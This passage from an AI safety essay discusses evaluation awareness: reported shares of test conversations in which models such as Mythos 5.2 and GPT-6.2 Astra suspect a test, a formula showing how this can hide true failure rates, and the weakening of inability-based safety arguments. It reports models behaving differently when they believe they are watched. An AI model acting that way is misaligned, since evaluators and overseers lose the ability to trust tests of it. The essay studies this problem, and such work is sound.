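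Later models more often act on a belief that they are being tested. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's audits. Investigators examine the model's internal processing in each test conversation, and a judge scores how much the model's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior. The share of conversations with a high score was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

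The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a higher figure with a looser criterion. In its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without acting on it, so the figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

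OpenAI's models show a similar trend. According to the AI newsletter Transformer, Astra mentioned much more often than Sol that it was being tested, and the evaluation group Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests of Astra less informative. GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

How much this matters depends on whether the awareness changes behavior. Let $a$ be the share of trials in which the model believes it is being tested, $f_1$ its failure rate in those trials, and $f_0$ its failure rate in the others. The measured failure rate is

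$f = a f_1 + (1-a) f_0$

Suppose testers measure a failure rate of 0.2%, and the model never fails when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of trials, its failure rate in the other trials is about 0.35%. If it suspects one in 96% of trials, its failure rate in the others is 5%, which is 25 times the measured rate. If suspicion makes no difference, the failure rate is 0.2% whether or not the model suspects a test.

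Cheema complains that Anthropic publishes almost nothing about this difference for Mythos 5.2 and doesn't say which direction it goes. Test awareness can make a model look either better or worse than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluator wants, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model might break a rule in a test because it thinks the rule is part of a puzzle.

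Making tests more realistic helps for a while, but a test that fooled one generation of models may not fool the next, because more capable models are better at spotting invented data or suspiciously convenient chances to misbehave. A brain-like agent raised in a sandbox would know nothing about such tests at first, but it could learn about them after deployment, which would complicate testing it again.

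### When a model is safe because it is weak

For some years, developers could argue that a model was safe to release because it was unable to do much harm. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described this practice and quoted the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Developers would then have to show that a capable model would not cause harm or that their safeguards would stop it.

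Such arguments were still important in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication.

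This is reassuring about the models they reviewed, but not about stronger ones. An argument that a model can't do something gets weaker as the model becomes more capable, even if its motives stay the same. The sandbox proposal has the same limitation, since its testers deliberately choose agents too weak to do serious harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues partly from motives. It claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones, but lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Experience with earlier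 models is reasonable evidence, but it is weaker when a new model may have new faults, as Astra did.

### Advantages on each side

Language models are easier to test just before release than brain-like agents. Evaluators can examine the weights that people will use, replay real situations, and draw on the experience of many users. They also start with a system that understands what people mean by honesty. A brain-like agent would have to learn this for itself, and its reward function would have to make it care about being honest.

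Small brain-like agents would be better for finding out why something goes wrong. OpenAI knew that Astra's gap had grown during reinforcement learning and had found a suspicious grader, but couldn't identify the cause. With small enough agents, researchers could remove one drive at a time and compare the results. They can do similar experiments with small language models, but most of the behavior would still come from the human text the models were trained on.

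In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that he wouldn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy, and that the lack of a scheming, mildly subhuman one to experiment on isn't the obstacle. That seems too dismissive of experiments, given how often researchers have wrongly predicted how much simpler agents would behave.

Developers could combine the two kinds of AI by taking a language model with a good safety record and letting it learn continually from rewards in the real world. Byrnes says he often thinks about a nightmare scenario in which someone decides that language models are fairly safe, adds open-ended reinforcement learning to make one more powerful, and never asks whether the original reasons for thinking it safe still apply. The new system would still write like a person and might pass all the old tests at first. But its weights would keep changing, and the influence of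 human text could fade as it learned. It would also start with a great deal of information about how people test AI, which an agent raised in a sandbox would lack.
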